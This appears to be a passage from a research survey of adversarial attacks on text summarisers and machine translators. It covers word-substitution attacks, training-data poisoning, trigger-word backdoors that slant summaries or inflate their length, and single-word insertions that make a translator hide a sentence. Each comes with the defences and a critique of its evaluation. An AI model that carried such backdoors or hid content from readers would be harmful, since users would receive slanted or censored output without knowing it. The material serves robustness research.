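By 2020 the leading summarisers were Transformers trained first on very large amounts of general text and then on example summaries. The best known are BART, T5 and Pegasus. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of keyword insertion on a summariser, whether one of these or a newer language model. Researchers have studied other attacks on summarisers, which aim to make the summary worse, keep a sentence out of it or slant it.

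*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) presents SummAttacker, the attack most similar to Seq2Sick. SummAttacker is an untargeted attack built for BART, and it works in three steps.

1. It finds the input word that receives the highest attention score over all the decoding steps. Names of people and places are exempt, to avoid changing facts.
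2. BART itself, used as a language model, proposes ten words that would fit in that place. A filter removes stop words and antonyms.
3. The program picks the candidate that lies most nearly in the direction in which the correct summary becomes less probable.

If *e*(*w*) is the embedding of the original word and *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct summary with respect to it, the last step chooses the candidate *w*′ with the largest value of

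cos(*e*(*w*′) − *e*(*w*), −*g*)

Unlike Seq2Sick, this method never leaves the vocabulary and considers only words that a language model finds plausible.

The attack changed one word per sentence on Gigaword and 5% of the tokens in CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles of about 700 words each. Chen and colleagues measured the damage with ROUGE, a family of scores from 0 to 100 for how much a summary overlaps with one written by a human. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. On Gigaword, the attack lowered the ROUGE-1 score of SSTIA, the newest summariser in their comparison, by 4.01 points to 36.55. On CNN/DailyMail, it lowered the average ROUGE score of another system, R3F, by 7.33 points.

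Three PhD students also checked the inputs, rating 100 original and 100 altered texts from 1 to 5. For Gigaword, the average score for meaning fell from 4.4 to 4.1 and the score for grammar from 4.7 to 4.5. For CNN/DailyMail, where the texts had many more changes, meaning fell from 4.4 to 4.0 and grammar from 4.6 to 4.2. These ratings support a claim of preserved meaning much better than a sentiment classifier does, although the students agreed with each other only moderately.

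A lower ROUGE score doesn't always mean the summary is wrong. In one example, the attack replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire", and the summariser wrote that winds were pushing a "bonfire" towards a ski resort. That is faithful to the altered text, but it loses points because the human summary uses "wildfire". The same summary also moved the resort from Idaho to California, which is a real error. In another example, the attack changed "spokesman" to "spokesperson", and the summary changed from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Both are correct, since Ramos was the president.

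Other examples are real errors. One sentence said that Barack Obama was asking voters to support "his government's economic policies". When the attack replaced "government" with "party", BART wrote "obama urges voters to back gop", which names the rival party. The attack had not targeted "gop", but the word got into the summary in the way Cheng and colleagues had described for their keywords. In the training data, "party" and "gop" occur together six times as often as "government" and "gop". Chen and colleagues also looked at 50 summaries that had got worse and found that the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals. *AdvSumm* (2025) includes a case in which an innocent edit, changing a person's name, led to a biased and unfaithful summary.

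### Keeping the opening sentences out

Summarisers rely heavily on the beginning of a text, a tendency called lead bias, because news articles usually put the main point there. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, used this bias to remove information from summaries. They imagine someone who plants a false story in several news outlets and wants to keep it out of the summaries that fact-checkers read.

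Their summarisers read two or more documents at once. They fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 examples from MultiNews, a collection of news articles, and did the same with a collection of scientific abstracts. They changed only the first two or three sentences of the first document. They tried eleven kinds of change, from deleting a single letter to moving the whole document to the end, and none requires access to the model. For changes to letters and words, they picked words that were distinctive for the text and also appeared in the original summary.

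They counted how often the opening sentences still made it into the summary. Here are the percentages for MultiNews and six of the conditions:

| Change | BART | T5 | Pegasus | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Letter deleted | 17.4 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Synonym | 36.2 | 43.6 | 38.6 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
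| Word in look-alike characters | 16.3 | 17.7 | 18.2 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
| Sentence paraphrased | 13.8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Document moved to the end | 10.9 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

The three dedicated summarisers dropped most opening sentences after a very small change. The chatbots hardly reacted to typing errors and synonyms, but they reacted more to look-alike characters. A Greek or Cyrillic letter can look the same as a Latin one, but a program treats it as a different symbol, so a familiar word turns into a string of rare tokens. In one example, the residents of a Russian city had to "shower in pairs to save water" during the World Cup. After the attack respelled "save" with look-alike characters, the summary left out the whole sentence.

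Moving the document to the end was the strongest attack on every model in the table. It keeps all the information and changes the order rather than the wording, so its success shows how much these systems, including the chatbots, depended on position.

Thota and Nilizadeh don't explain how they decide whether a sentence is "present" in a summary that may paraphrase it, and a strict test would count some reworded sentences as missing. The chatbots are from early 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The goal is also very different from keyword insertion, because any summary without the target sentence will do, while inserting a particular word requires steering the decoder towards it.

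### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who can tamper with a summariser's training examples doesn't need to touch the texts that it later summarises. Thota and Nilizadeh chose which examples to corrupt with influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a single training example affects a model's behaviour. The influence of a training example *a* on a test example *b* is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = −∇*L*(*b*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*a*)

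where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly speaking, the score is large if learning from *a* moves the weights in a direction that matters for *b*. Computing *H*⁻¹ exactly is out of the question for a model with hundreds of millions of weights, so they used an approximation.

The researchers replaced the summaries in the most influential of 2,000 training examples and left the source documents unchanged. In one version, GPT-3.5 inverted the sentiment of each summary. In another, GPT-2, chosen because it lacked the safeguards of later models, added toxic remarks. The researchers corrupted between 50 and 1,000 examples (2.5% to 50%) and retrained the summariser.

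Poisoning 5% of the training data had only a slight effect, but poisoning 30% drastically changed the behaviour of all three summarisers. The effect also carried over from one model to another. When T5 was trained on poisoned examples selected with BART, poisoning 10% of the data inverted the sentiment of 23% of the MultiNews summaries, and poisoning 20% inverted 80%. On the scientific abstracts, the same poisoning rates inverted 9% and 58%. Toxic summaries were less effective at inverting sentiment, with inversion rates of 5% and 8% on MultiNews.

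The inversions can be so crude that a reader would notice them at once. After training with 10% poisoned data, a model summarised a report about a burglary as "Thieves have not stolen more than 2 million worth of books", and went on to negate nearly everything else. As a subtler side effect, poisoned models began to copy sentences from the source instead of rephrasing them. BART did this at poisoning rates of 7.5% and above.

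Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, extended the work to nine models, including the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and to less obvious kinds of poison. One kind alters a single name, date or number in each summary, and another changes how a summary portrays a social group. The poisoned models scored normally on ROUGE, so a routine quality check would miss the attack, but they all copied more from their sources than before.

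Defenders can use the same influence scores as attackers. When 10% of the data was poisoned, most of the corrupted examples were among the 20% with the highest influence. A filter for sentiment, toxicity, false facts and bias then picked them out with a precision of 86% to 96%, depending on the model and the attack. To remove their effect, Thota and Nilizadeh trained the model to raise its loss on these examples instead of lowering it. This eliminated the unwanted behaviour in about 85% of cases and barely lowered ROUGE scores.

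For a defender who has only the finished model, they propose a test based on lead bias. If *E* is the share of opening sentences that a model leaves out of its summaries, the score is

(*E* with altered openings − *E* with normal openings) / *E* with normal openings

Clean models scored 3.0 on average and poisoned ones at least 8.2, so a threshold of 7.5 separated them perfectly. However, *E* cannot exceed 100%, so a model can reach 7.5 only if it normally leaves out fewer than 11.8% of opening sentences. The clean BART from the 2024 experiments left out 12.6% on MultiNews, which limits its score to 6.9, and a poisoned model that normally left out the same share would go undetected.

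### Summarisers with a built-in slant

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Earlier backdoors in encoder-decoder models made them write a fixed phrase, which is the same result as keyword insertion. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) built summarisers that give their output a chosen slant whenever a text mentions a chosen name. For example, the summary of any article about a certain politician could be positive, without the attacker having to write or edit the article.

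Training such a model is difficult because the attacker has no slanted summaries to train it on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a second model, such as a sentiment classifier, to score the summariser's output during training. The classifier takes words as input, but the summariser produces logits, and picking the top word at each position would stop gradients from flowing back to the summariser. They therefore turn the logits into probabilities and use these as weights to average the classifier's word embeddings. The resulting "pseudo-word" blends all the words that the summariser might write at that position. Gradients can flow through it, so the summariser learns to favour positive words among those that fit the context.

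The full loss balances four aims. Let *x* be a normal text and *x*\* the same text with the trigger inserted:

*α* · *L*_summary(*x*) + (1 − *α*) · *L*_slant(*x*\*) + (1/*c*) · [*α* · *L*_summary(*x*\*) + (1 − *α*) · *L*_opposite(*x*)]

The model should summarise normal texts well and slant its summaries of texts that contain the trigger. It should also keep the slanted summaries accurate and avoid slanting normal ones, but these two goals get less weight, set by *c*. Without the part in square brackets, the model produced text that always passed the classifier but had a ROUGE-1 score close to zero.

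Most of the experiments used a small version of BART and the trigger word "Bolshevik". On XSum, a collection of BBC articles, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% with a clean model to 65.3% with a backdoored model when the trigger was present, while ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, the backdoored model was as accurate as the clean one and no more positive. The rise was 23.5 points for summaries of chat dialogues but only 2.5 for Newsroom, a collection from 38 news publishers. It also varied with the trigger, from 8 points for "David Attenborough" to almost 30 for "Mozilla".

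The classifier that judged whether a summary was positive was also used to train the summariser, so some of the increase may come from words that this classifier happens to score as positive. In one example, "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park" counts as the positive version of a story.

Summarisers also shift the tone of their sources when nobody has tampered with them. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the language models it studied changed the framing, for instance from neutral to negative, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, while one small model did so in 34.5%. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the source article supported about 83% of the sentences in AI browsers' news summaries, and that the summaries were less partisan and less negative than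 the articles. A moderate positive slant would therefore be hard to spot in a single summary.

The slant can spread to models that the attacker never touches. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a backdoored model to write almost 80,000 slanted summaries and added them to the 204,000 clean examples in XSum. A new model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries for 53.7% of texts with the trigger. When the victim instead trained a downloaded backdoored summariser further on clean data, only 44.8% were positive, close to the normal 41.2%.

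To detect such models, a defender inserts one candidate name after another into many texts and measures how much the summaries change. A name that changes them far more than the others is probably a trigger. In a test with 40 company names, the method found the trigger "Twitter" but also reacted strongly to "Facebook", probably because the two words have similar meanings. The defender has to guess the trigger and include it among the candidates.

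A backdoor can also target the length of a summary. The backdoor in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) makes a summariser write several times more text than the user asked for, which costs the operator money. The attacker poisons 2% of the training examples that ask for a brief summary by pairing them with long ones. The trigger can be an ordinary word like "Briefly", and many of its synonyms work too, so honest users set it off by accident. The long summaries are fluent and accurate, so a quality check would find nothing wrong with them.

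## How well do the attacks work on translators?

Reported success rates for forcing a chosen word into a translation range from under 5% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers picked the word and whether they required the rest of the translation to stay the same.

### Removing or replacing a word by misspelling

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained translators from French, German and Czech into English on transcripts of TED talks, then attacked them. The encoder builds each word's embedding from its letters, so any misspelling also gets an embedding, which may lie close to that of an unrelated word. Ebrahimi's doctoral dissertation (2018) gives an example from a model of similar design, in which changing "Alps" to "llps" moved the embedding next to those of "lips" and "laps".

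The attack can replace a letter, insert one, delete one or swap two neighbours, and it uses the gradient to rank the possible edits. The model represents a letter as a list of numbers, with a 1 at that letter's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Replacing letter *a* with letter *b* turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the loss *J* changes by about

∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a

If the derivative is 0.2 for the current letter, 0.9 for "6" and −0.1 for "k", then switching to "6" would raise the loss by about 0.7 and switching to "k" would lower it by about 0.3. One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for every letter in the sentence. The estimates are rough. On the German test set, their rank correlation with the actual increases in loss was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

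The loss for a single output word is its cross-entropy. The attack maximises this loss to remove a word, or minimises the loss for a new word to put it in the old one's place. Replacement is harder, so for that task the program keeps the five most promising series of edits at each step instead of only the best one.

Neither loss takes the other output words into account, and an edit may wreck them. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compare the result with the best possible one. Let *T* be the original translation, *T*_adv the translation after the attack, and *T*_p the original translation with only the target word changed. The attack succeeds if

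BLEU(*T*, *T*_adv) / BLEU(*T*, *T*_p) ≥ *α*

Suppose the original translation has ten words and the attacker wants to replace the fifth. A perfect attack gives a BLEU of 0.66. If the ninth word changes too, BLEU falls to 0.39 and the ratio is 0.60, which an *α* of 0.5 would accept and an *α* of 0.7 would reject. (Taken literally, the formula also accepts an attack that changes nothing, since the old translation overlaps perfectly with itself. Presumably they applied it only where the old word had gone.)

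Attacks that succeeded in removing a word from the translation changed 1.5 to 1.9 letters on average, depending on the language, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 for random edits. These averages include cases in which the rest of the translation also became much worse.

Replacing a word worked less often, even when the new word was the decoder's second-ranked one. The graphed success rates stay below about 35% for French, 40% for German and 50% for Czech, even for lenient values of *α*. The hundredth-ranked word worked less than a tenth as often, so its success rates were under 5%.

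The paper and the dissertation give these examples for German. The last one uses the hundredth-ranked word and the others use the second.

| German word | Misspelling | English before | English after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feministin | FbeminisMin | feminist | ruin |
| System | Sysetm | system | scheme |
| nervös | nOrjvöss | nervous | nerdy |
| seltenes | zwelenems | rare | common |
| Lücke | Zrcke | gap | bridge |
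| Wettbewerb | erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt | competition | throwaway |

Some of these mistakes are worse than others. "Scheme" is close in meaning to "system", so that attack did little damage. "Bridge" is a reasonable guess, because "Zrcke" is two edits away from both "Lücke" (gap) and "Brücke" (bridge). Only the context, which is about filling something, favours "gap". The change from "feminist" to "ruin" is a clear error, since a German reader would still recognise the misspelt word and the rest of the translation stayed the same. "Common" for "rare" reverses the meaning, but few readers would recognise "zwelenems" as any word.

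Ebrahimi suggests that changing one input word often affects only one output word because the model has learned, through attention, to align words in the two languages. This makes controlled replacement possible.

These translators failed so easily that causing some failure hardly distinguished a good attack from a bad one. The German-English translator normally scored about 32 BLEU, a common measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. Inserting one random letter into every word lowered the score to 4.31, and choosing the letters by gradient lowered it only slightly further, to 3.91. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recommend judging attacks by whether they reach a specific goal.

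### Seq2Sick on picture captions

Cheng and colleagues also tested Seq2Sick on an English-German translator, an LSTM they had trained on 453,000 sentence pairs. They attacked 500 picture captions averaging 11.5 words. The keywords were randomly chosen German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

| Attack | Words changed | Share of an average input | Success | Input BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 keyword | 1.8 | 16% | 100.0% | 0.705 |
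| 2 keywords | 4.0 | 35% | 91.0% | 0.303 |
| 3 keywords | 5.3 | 46% | 69.6% | 0.205 |
| Non-overlapping | 3.5 | 30% | 89.4% | 0.349 |

The success rate for three keywords is much higher than the 43.0% that the same attack reached on Gigaword summaries. One likely reason is that a translation is about as long as its source, so it has more room for three extra words than a short headline does. But the attack replaced almost half of the caption to get those words in, so the altered input is not close to the original in any useful sense.

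A translator is supposed to translate everything, so putting the keyword's English equivalent into the sentence would be a stronger baseline for translation than it is for summaries. An attacker who wants "Hund" in the German output can usually get it by writing "dog". This changes one word per keyword, fewer than Seq2Sick needed. A gradient search is interesting only if it can produce "Hund" without the word "dog" in the input.

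In Seq2Sick's published translation example, only one of the two target keywords would be a mistranslation. The keywords were "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits). The attack changed a caption beginning "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". The altered caption contains the word "dog", so "Hund" is a correct translation, but nobody in it sits, so "sitzt" would be an error. The summariser examples with "police" and "arrest" show the same mixture of correct and incorrect keywords.

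The translator was also weak even without an attack. It rendered "A child is splashing in the water" as "Ein Kind im Wasser", which leaves out the splashing. Its training text came from sources such as parliamentary debates and news commentary, which contain few sentences like these captions. The 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a translator handling the kind of text it was trained for.

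### Choosing replacements with a language model

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked stronger translators that they had not trained themselves: openly available Marian Transformer models for English-French and English-German. For each language pair, they picked 1,000 sentences at random from WMT14, a standard translation test set. The test sentences averaged 27 words for French and 26 for German.

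Their attack adds the keyword's cross-entropy at the easiest output position to a penalty for changes in meaning:

−log *p*(keyword) + *λ* · (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1 − cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ′))

Here *n* is the number of input tokens, and *v*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ′ are the language-model embeddings of the original and the altered token.

The gradient moves the translator's embeddings, but the penalty is computed from the language model's embeddings. The two models represent words by unrelated lists of numbers, so one model's list can't replace the other's. Sadrizadeh and colleagues connect them with a linear map *L*, a table of weights that turns a translator embedding into a language-model embedding. To learn the map, they put it in front of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained both to predict the next token in the WikiText-103 text collection. GPT-2 could predict well only if *L* turned the translator's embeddings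 into ones GPT-2 could use. Because the map is linear, the gradient of the penalty passes directly back through it to the translator's embeddings.

After a gradient step has moved an embedding to *e*′, the program uses the same map, *L*, to project it back to a vocabulary token. It picks the token *e* with the smallest angle between *L*(*e*) and *L*(*e*′), so the replacement is the nearest token in the language model's embedding space, not the translator's.

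To see how strict the penalty is, suppose one token in a 27-token sentence changes, and the old and new tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.4. The average distance is then 0.6/27, or about 0.022. With the starting weight of 10, the penalty is 0.22, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the keyword's probability by at least 25%. When the program retries with a weight of 4, a rise of about 9% is enough, and with a weight of 1, about 2%.

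The researchers tried two kinds of keyword. One was the word for "war" ("guerre" in French and "Krieg" in German), whatever the sentence was about. The other was the *n*th most likely word at a given position in the output. Ebrahimi and colleagues had fixed that position in advance, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues chose the position where the *n*th-ranked word was closest to the top-ranked one.

| Keyword | Attack | French: success | French: similarity | German: success | German: similarity |
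|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 2023 attack | 99.29% | 0.83 | 83.84% | 0.77 |
| | Seq2Sick | 86.68% | 0.73 | 27.41% | 0.74 |
| 2nd | 2023 attack | 76.13% | 0.91 | 78.60% | 0.90 |
| | Seq2Sick | 69.26% | 0.92 | 68.66% | 0.92 |
| 10th | 2023 attack | 80.84% | 0.87 | 75.25% | 0.86 |
| | Seq2Sick | 63.93% | 0.88 | 61.71% | 0.86 |
| 100th | 2023 attack | 85.50% | 0.84 | 80.83% | 0.83 |
| | Seq2Sick | 61.87% | 0.83 | 62.58% | 0.81 |

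The similarity score compares the original and altered inputs using a separate model that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers. A score of 1 means there is no difference by this measure. The newer attack succeeded more often in every case.

The similarity scores are averages over successful attacks only, so the two methods' averages cover different sentences. For "Krieg", the newer attack's average covers about three times as many sentences as Seq2Sick's. Seq2Sick probably succeeded mainly on the easier sentences, which would flatter its score. The newer attack still scored slightly higher, 0.77 against 0.74. (Most of the success rates aren't multiples of 0.1%, as they would be with exactly 1,000 sentences. The researchers must have left some out, perhaps those whose translation already contained the keyword.)

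Surprisingly, the French word for "war", "guerre", was easier to insert than the second most likely word, even though the decoder was already close to writing the runner-up and most of the sentences presumably had nothing to do with war. This may be because "guerre" has an obvious English equivalent, so the search can get it into the output by putting "war" or a related word into the input. The runner-up may be an article or a piece of a word, which no single English word reliably produces. The similarity scores fit this explanation, since the altered inputs were less similar to the originals for "guerre" (0.83) than for the runner-up (0.91). Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't publish an example with "guerre" that would show whether the explanation is right.

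They also don't explain why Seq2Sick's success rate fell from 86.68% for "guerre" to 27.41% for "Krieg". German compounds may be part of the reason. For example, "war crimes" becomes the single word "Kriegsverbrechen", which may not count as containing the keyword.

For the newer attack on French, the success rate rose with *n*, from 76.13% to 85.50%, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues had found a steep fall. The results are compatible because the two studies define success differently. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the new word in one particular place and the rest of the translation intact. Sadrizadeh and colleagues accept the word anywhere and treat further damage to the translation, measured by the fall in its BLEU score, as an advantage. Inserting "guerre" lowered the score by 20% with their attack and by 28% with Seq2Sick. By Ebrahimi and colleagues' standard, the smaller fall would probably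 be better.

### When the forced word is a synonym

Sadrizadeh and colleagues give the example of a demand that "not one dollar out of the rescue package" go to "additional bureaucracy". Marian translated "rescue package" as "plan de sauvetage". The second most likely word in place of "plan" was "programme", so "programme" became the keyword.

The attack replaced "bureaucracy" with "workforce" (printed as "workforc"), and the translation changed to include "programme de sauvetage". This counts as a success because the keyword appears in the translation and its English equivalent is not in the input. But the translator made no mistake, since "programme de sauvetage" is an acceptable way to say "rescue package" and "main-d'œuvre" is a correct translation of "workforce".

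Seq2Sick replaced "package" with "Programs" and got "programmes de sauvetage", which is also a correct translation of the altered sentence. Because "programmes" is plural, whether it contains the keyword depends on how the model splits the word into tokens. Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe their own change as more subtle and less related to the keyword than Seq2Sick's. They are right, and their change shows that a word near the end of the sentence affected how the model translated "package", though it doesn't show a translation error.

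Such cases are likely to be common when the keyword is the runner-up, the word that the translator would most readily have written instead. At the position where the top two words are closest, the runner-up is often just as good. Suppose "plan" has a logit of 6.1 and "programme" 5.9. If these were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 55% and 45%, and almost any change to the sentence could reverse their order. Two human translators might also differ over which word to use. The change from "system" to "scheme" in Ebrahimi's dissertation is similar.

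The hundredth most likely word is less likely to be a synonym, and a fixed word such as "guerre" hardly ever is. But with those keywords, the attack may instead add the keyword's meaning to the input. Wu and colleagues later used a bilingual dictionary to check how often this happens. So neither kind of success rate can be treated as an error rate without checking the altered sentences.

### Removing a word by changing the words around it

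Wu and colleagues' own attack, TWGA, tries to remove a word's translation instead of inserting a keyword. It avoids this problem because it may change any word in the sentence except that one. If the word is "working", it is still in the English sentence after the attack, and the translator should still translate it. The attack succeeds only if none of the word's Chinese translations in the dictionary appears in the output.

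TWGA succeeded in 82.82% of cases against an LSTM and 72.91% against a Transformer. It changed about 12% of the tokens in sentences averaging about 36 words. Replacing roughly a third of the tokens at random removed the translation in only 10.60% of cases for the Transformer, so most of TWGA's success comes from its search rather than from disrupting the sentence. Seq2Sick with its loss reversed reached 47.19%. On a much larger set of 53,834 web examples, TWGA's success rate fell to 57.87%.

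These are better evidence of errors than the keyword results, but the translator may still have used a good Chinese word that the dictionary doesn't list. The attack may also have made the surrounding text so strange that the word no longer has a clear meaning. Human raters judged 100 of TWGA's altered sentences and called 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless.

### Hiding a whole sentence

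Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, inserted a single word to make a translator leave out an entire sentence. The attacker starts with a harmless sentence and adds a second one that should stay hidden. The program then looks for a word to put between them that makes the whole text translate the same way as the harmless sentence alone. People who rely on the translation would not see the second sentence.

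The search adjusts one embedding only, and works as follows.

1. Put a random token between the two sentences.
2. Compute how improbable the translator finds the harmless sentence's translation, given the whole text, and move the token's embedding to make that translation more probable.
3. Find the 20 real tokens nearest to the new point.
4. Choose the one that makes the whole text most natural according to GPT-2.
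5. Translate the text. Stop if the result is within five token edits of the harmless sentence's translation, and otherwise go back to step 2, up to 100 times.

In the published example, the harmless sentence reports that the website of the NSA, an American intelligence agency, had been down for hours. The hidden sentence comes next, with "Although" as the inserted word: "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone." Marian translated the report about the website into French and left out the password.

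The researchers tested five hidden sentences on three translators. The third translator, mBART50, is a multilingual model.

| Hidden sentence | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's all fake | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| I planted the bomb | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| the secret code is HX532 | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| the revolution will begin at 6pm | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone | 58% | 14% | 58% |
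| Average | 76% | 50% | 71% |

Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that longer sentences were harder to hide, and confirmed this by testing longer and longer parts of one sentence. But length isn't the only factor, because the sentence about the secret code was harder to hide from all three translators than the longer one about the revolution. Translators usually copy codes such as "HX532" unchanged, which may make the codes harder to suppress.

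The shortest sentence, "It's all fake", needs only about five tokens in French, so a translation that included it in full could still fall within the limit of five token edits and count as a success. Adding five tokens to a 27-token translation lowers its BLEU score against the original to about 0.84. Successful attacks with this sentence averaged 0.96 on Marian's French translations, so at most about a quarter of those translations could have included it in full.

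More importantly, the researchers don't report how often a translator leaves out the second sentence when a random word, or no word at all, stands between the two. Translators trained mainly on single sentences may drop part of a longer text without any attack. On the other hand, the search may have missed words that would have worked. With only one token to choose, an attacker could try all of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary without needing gradients.

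An earlier method called Suffix-Dropper hid the sentences about equally often, but it made the text much less natural. For Marian's French translations, the average perplexity of the altered text was 194 with Suffix-Dropper and 105 with the new attack. In one reported example, placing the word "this" after a sentence about horse meat in British beef products made DeepL, a commercial translator, omit the next sentence.

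This attack doesn't need to change what the input means. The hidden sentence is still there in plain English, and any correct translation would include it. Omitting it is therefore an error, however one judges the inserted word.

### Attacks with other goals

A single keyword may have little effect on the overall message. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) therefore aims to change the category that a text classifier assigns to the translation. The attack replaces input words, guided by the classifier's scores. Untargeted attacks also lowered translation quality, but they changed the category much less often. A translation can lose many BLEU points and still convey roughly the same message.

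Some attacks from 2025 and 2026 again aim to worsen translations in general. The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) lowered BLEU scores by up to 64% on the online translators of Baidu, Alibaba and Google. A targeted attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes the translator produce a chosen meaning, but it alters sound recordings instead of text.

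Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translators get them wrong. They wanted to build harder test sets because modern translators do so well on existing ones. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, writes several versions of each sentence. A program scores each version, and training makes high-scoring kinds of rewrite more likely. The score rewards a drop in estimated translation quality, as well as correct grammar, similar length and roughly the same meaning as the original.

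On WMT25, a recent test set, the rewrites lowered the average quality of Italian translations from 0.63 to 0.48 on COMET, an automatic score from 0 to 1. Without this training, the same language model left quality at 0.64, although it was also instructed to write sentences that are hard to translate. The rewrites contained fewer grammatical errors than the original sentences. Human raters also found a substantial drop in the quality of German translations, so the effect was not limited to the language used in training.

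The scoring avoids the problem with the "programme" example. The quality model compares each translation with the rewritten sentence, not with a correct translation of the original, so a faithful translation of a changed sentence should get a good score. The weakness is that the language model can learn to exploit the quality model. After 3,500 training steps, the language model had begun to repeat itself, with the word pair "high high" appearing 1,965 times in its rewrites. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used the version from step 2,000, which still wrote varied sentences.

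## How are the change to the input and the damage to the output measured?

A test of an attack produces two inputs, the original and the altered one, and an output for each. With translators there is usually also a reference, a human translation of the original input. Researchers compare the two inputs to judge how small the change was. They compare the new output with the reference, or with the old output, to judge the damage. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that there is no standard way to measure how far apart two sentences are in meaning. Researchers therefore use a variety of substitutes:

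| Measure | Side | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Output | Share of attacked inputs for which the attacker reached the goal |
| Words changed | Input | Number of words that differ from the original |
| Normalised edit distance | Input | Fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one input into the other, divided by the input's length |
| BLEU | Both | Overlap in runs of one to four words |
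| chrF | Both | Overlap in runs of one to six characters |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | Input | Cosine similarity of two lists of numbers that a model computes from the two sentences |
| Perplexity | Input | How improbable a language model finds the altered text |
| Relative decrease in BLEU | Output | Share of the original BLEU score that the attack removes |
| COMET | Output | A trained model's estimate of translation quality |
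| Queries | Neither | Number of times the attack runs the model |
| Human ratings | Both | People's scores for meaning, fluency or translation quality |

### Success rates with different goals

Two success rates are comparable only if the attacks had the same goal. Cheng and colleagues count an attack as successful if all the keywords appear in the output. Ebrahimi and colleagues also want to preserve the rest of the translation, so they require it to keep at least a share *α* of the best possible BLEU score. The attack that turned "feminist" into "ruin" kept 100% of that score and the one that turned "competition" into "throwaway" kept 70%, so with an *α* of 0.8 only the first would count as a success.

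In *TransFool*, an untargeted attack on machine translation, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) count an attack as successful if the BLEU score falls below half its original value. *Vision-fused Attack* uses nearly the same rule. Both papers cite Ebrahimi and colleagues for it, but Ebrahimi and colleagues apply the reverse, counting an attack as failed if the translation changes too much.

### Measures of the change to the input

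Counting changed words gives every word equal weight, so replacing "helps" with "arrests" counts the same as replacing "the" with "a". It also doesn't account for sentence length. Two changed words are 7% of an average Gigaword sentence but 17% of an average picture caption, which is why Wu and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the input. Word and token counts can also differ, since replacing one rare word can change several tokens.

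BLEU works with whole words, so "helps" and "helped" are as different as "helps" and "banana". chrF gives partial credit for shared letters. Let *P* be the share of character runs in the altered text that also occur in the original, and *R* the share of runs in the original that also occur in the altered text, both averaged over runs of one to six characters. The usual version of the score is

chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

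which gives more weight to *R*. Take "The drug is safe" as the original. "The drug is unsafe" has a chrF of 0.72 and "The medicine is safe" only 0.39, although the first reverses the meaning and the second keeps it. chrF works well for inflections and typing errors, but it can't recognise a synonym or a negation.

Sentence embeddings are meant to capture meaning, and the Universal Sentence Encoder is the model usually used to produce them. The absolute similarity scores mean little because they depend on the model. In the TransFool tests on English-French, Sadrizadeh and colleagues scored the same altered sentences with three models, and the average similarity was 0.85 with the Universal Sentence Encoder, 0.95 with BERTScore and 0.65 with BLEURT-20. The ranking of attacks can also change with the model. Against the translator mBART50 on English-German, a simpler attack that swaps words for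 their neighbours scored higher than TransFool with the Universal Sentence Encoder (0.86 versus 0.83) but lower with BERTScore (0.93 versus 0.95).

These models can also miss a changed fact. In one example that Sadrizadeh and colleagues present as similar to the original sentence, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The topic and wording are similar, but the new sentence makes a claim about a different place.

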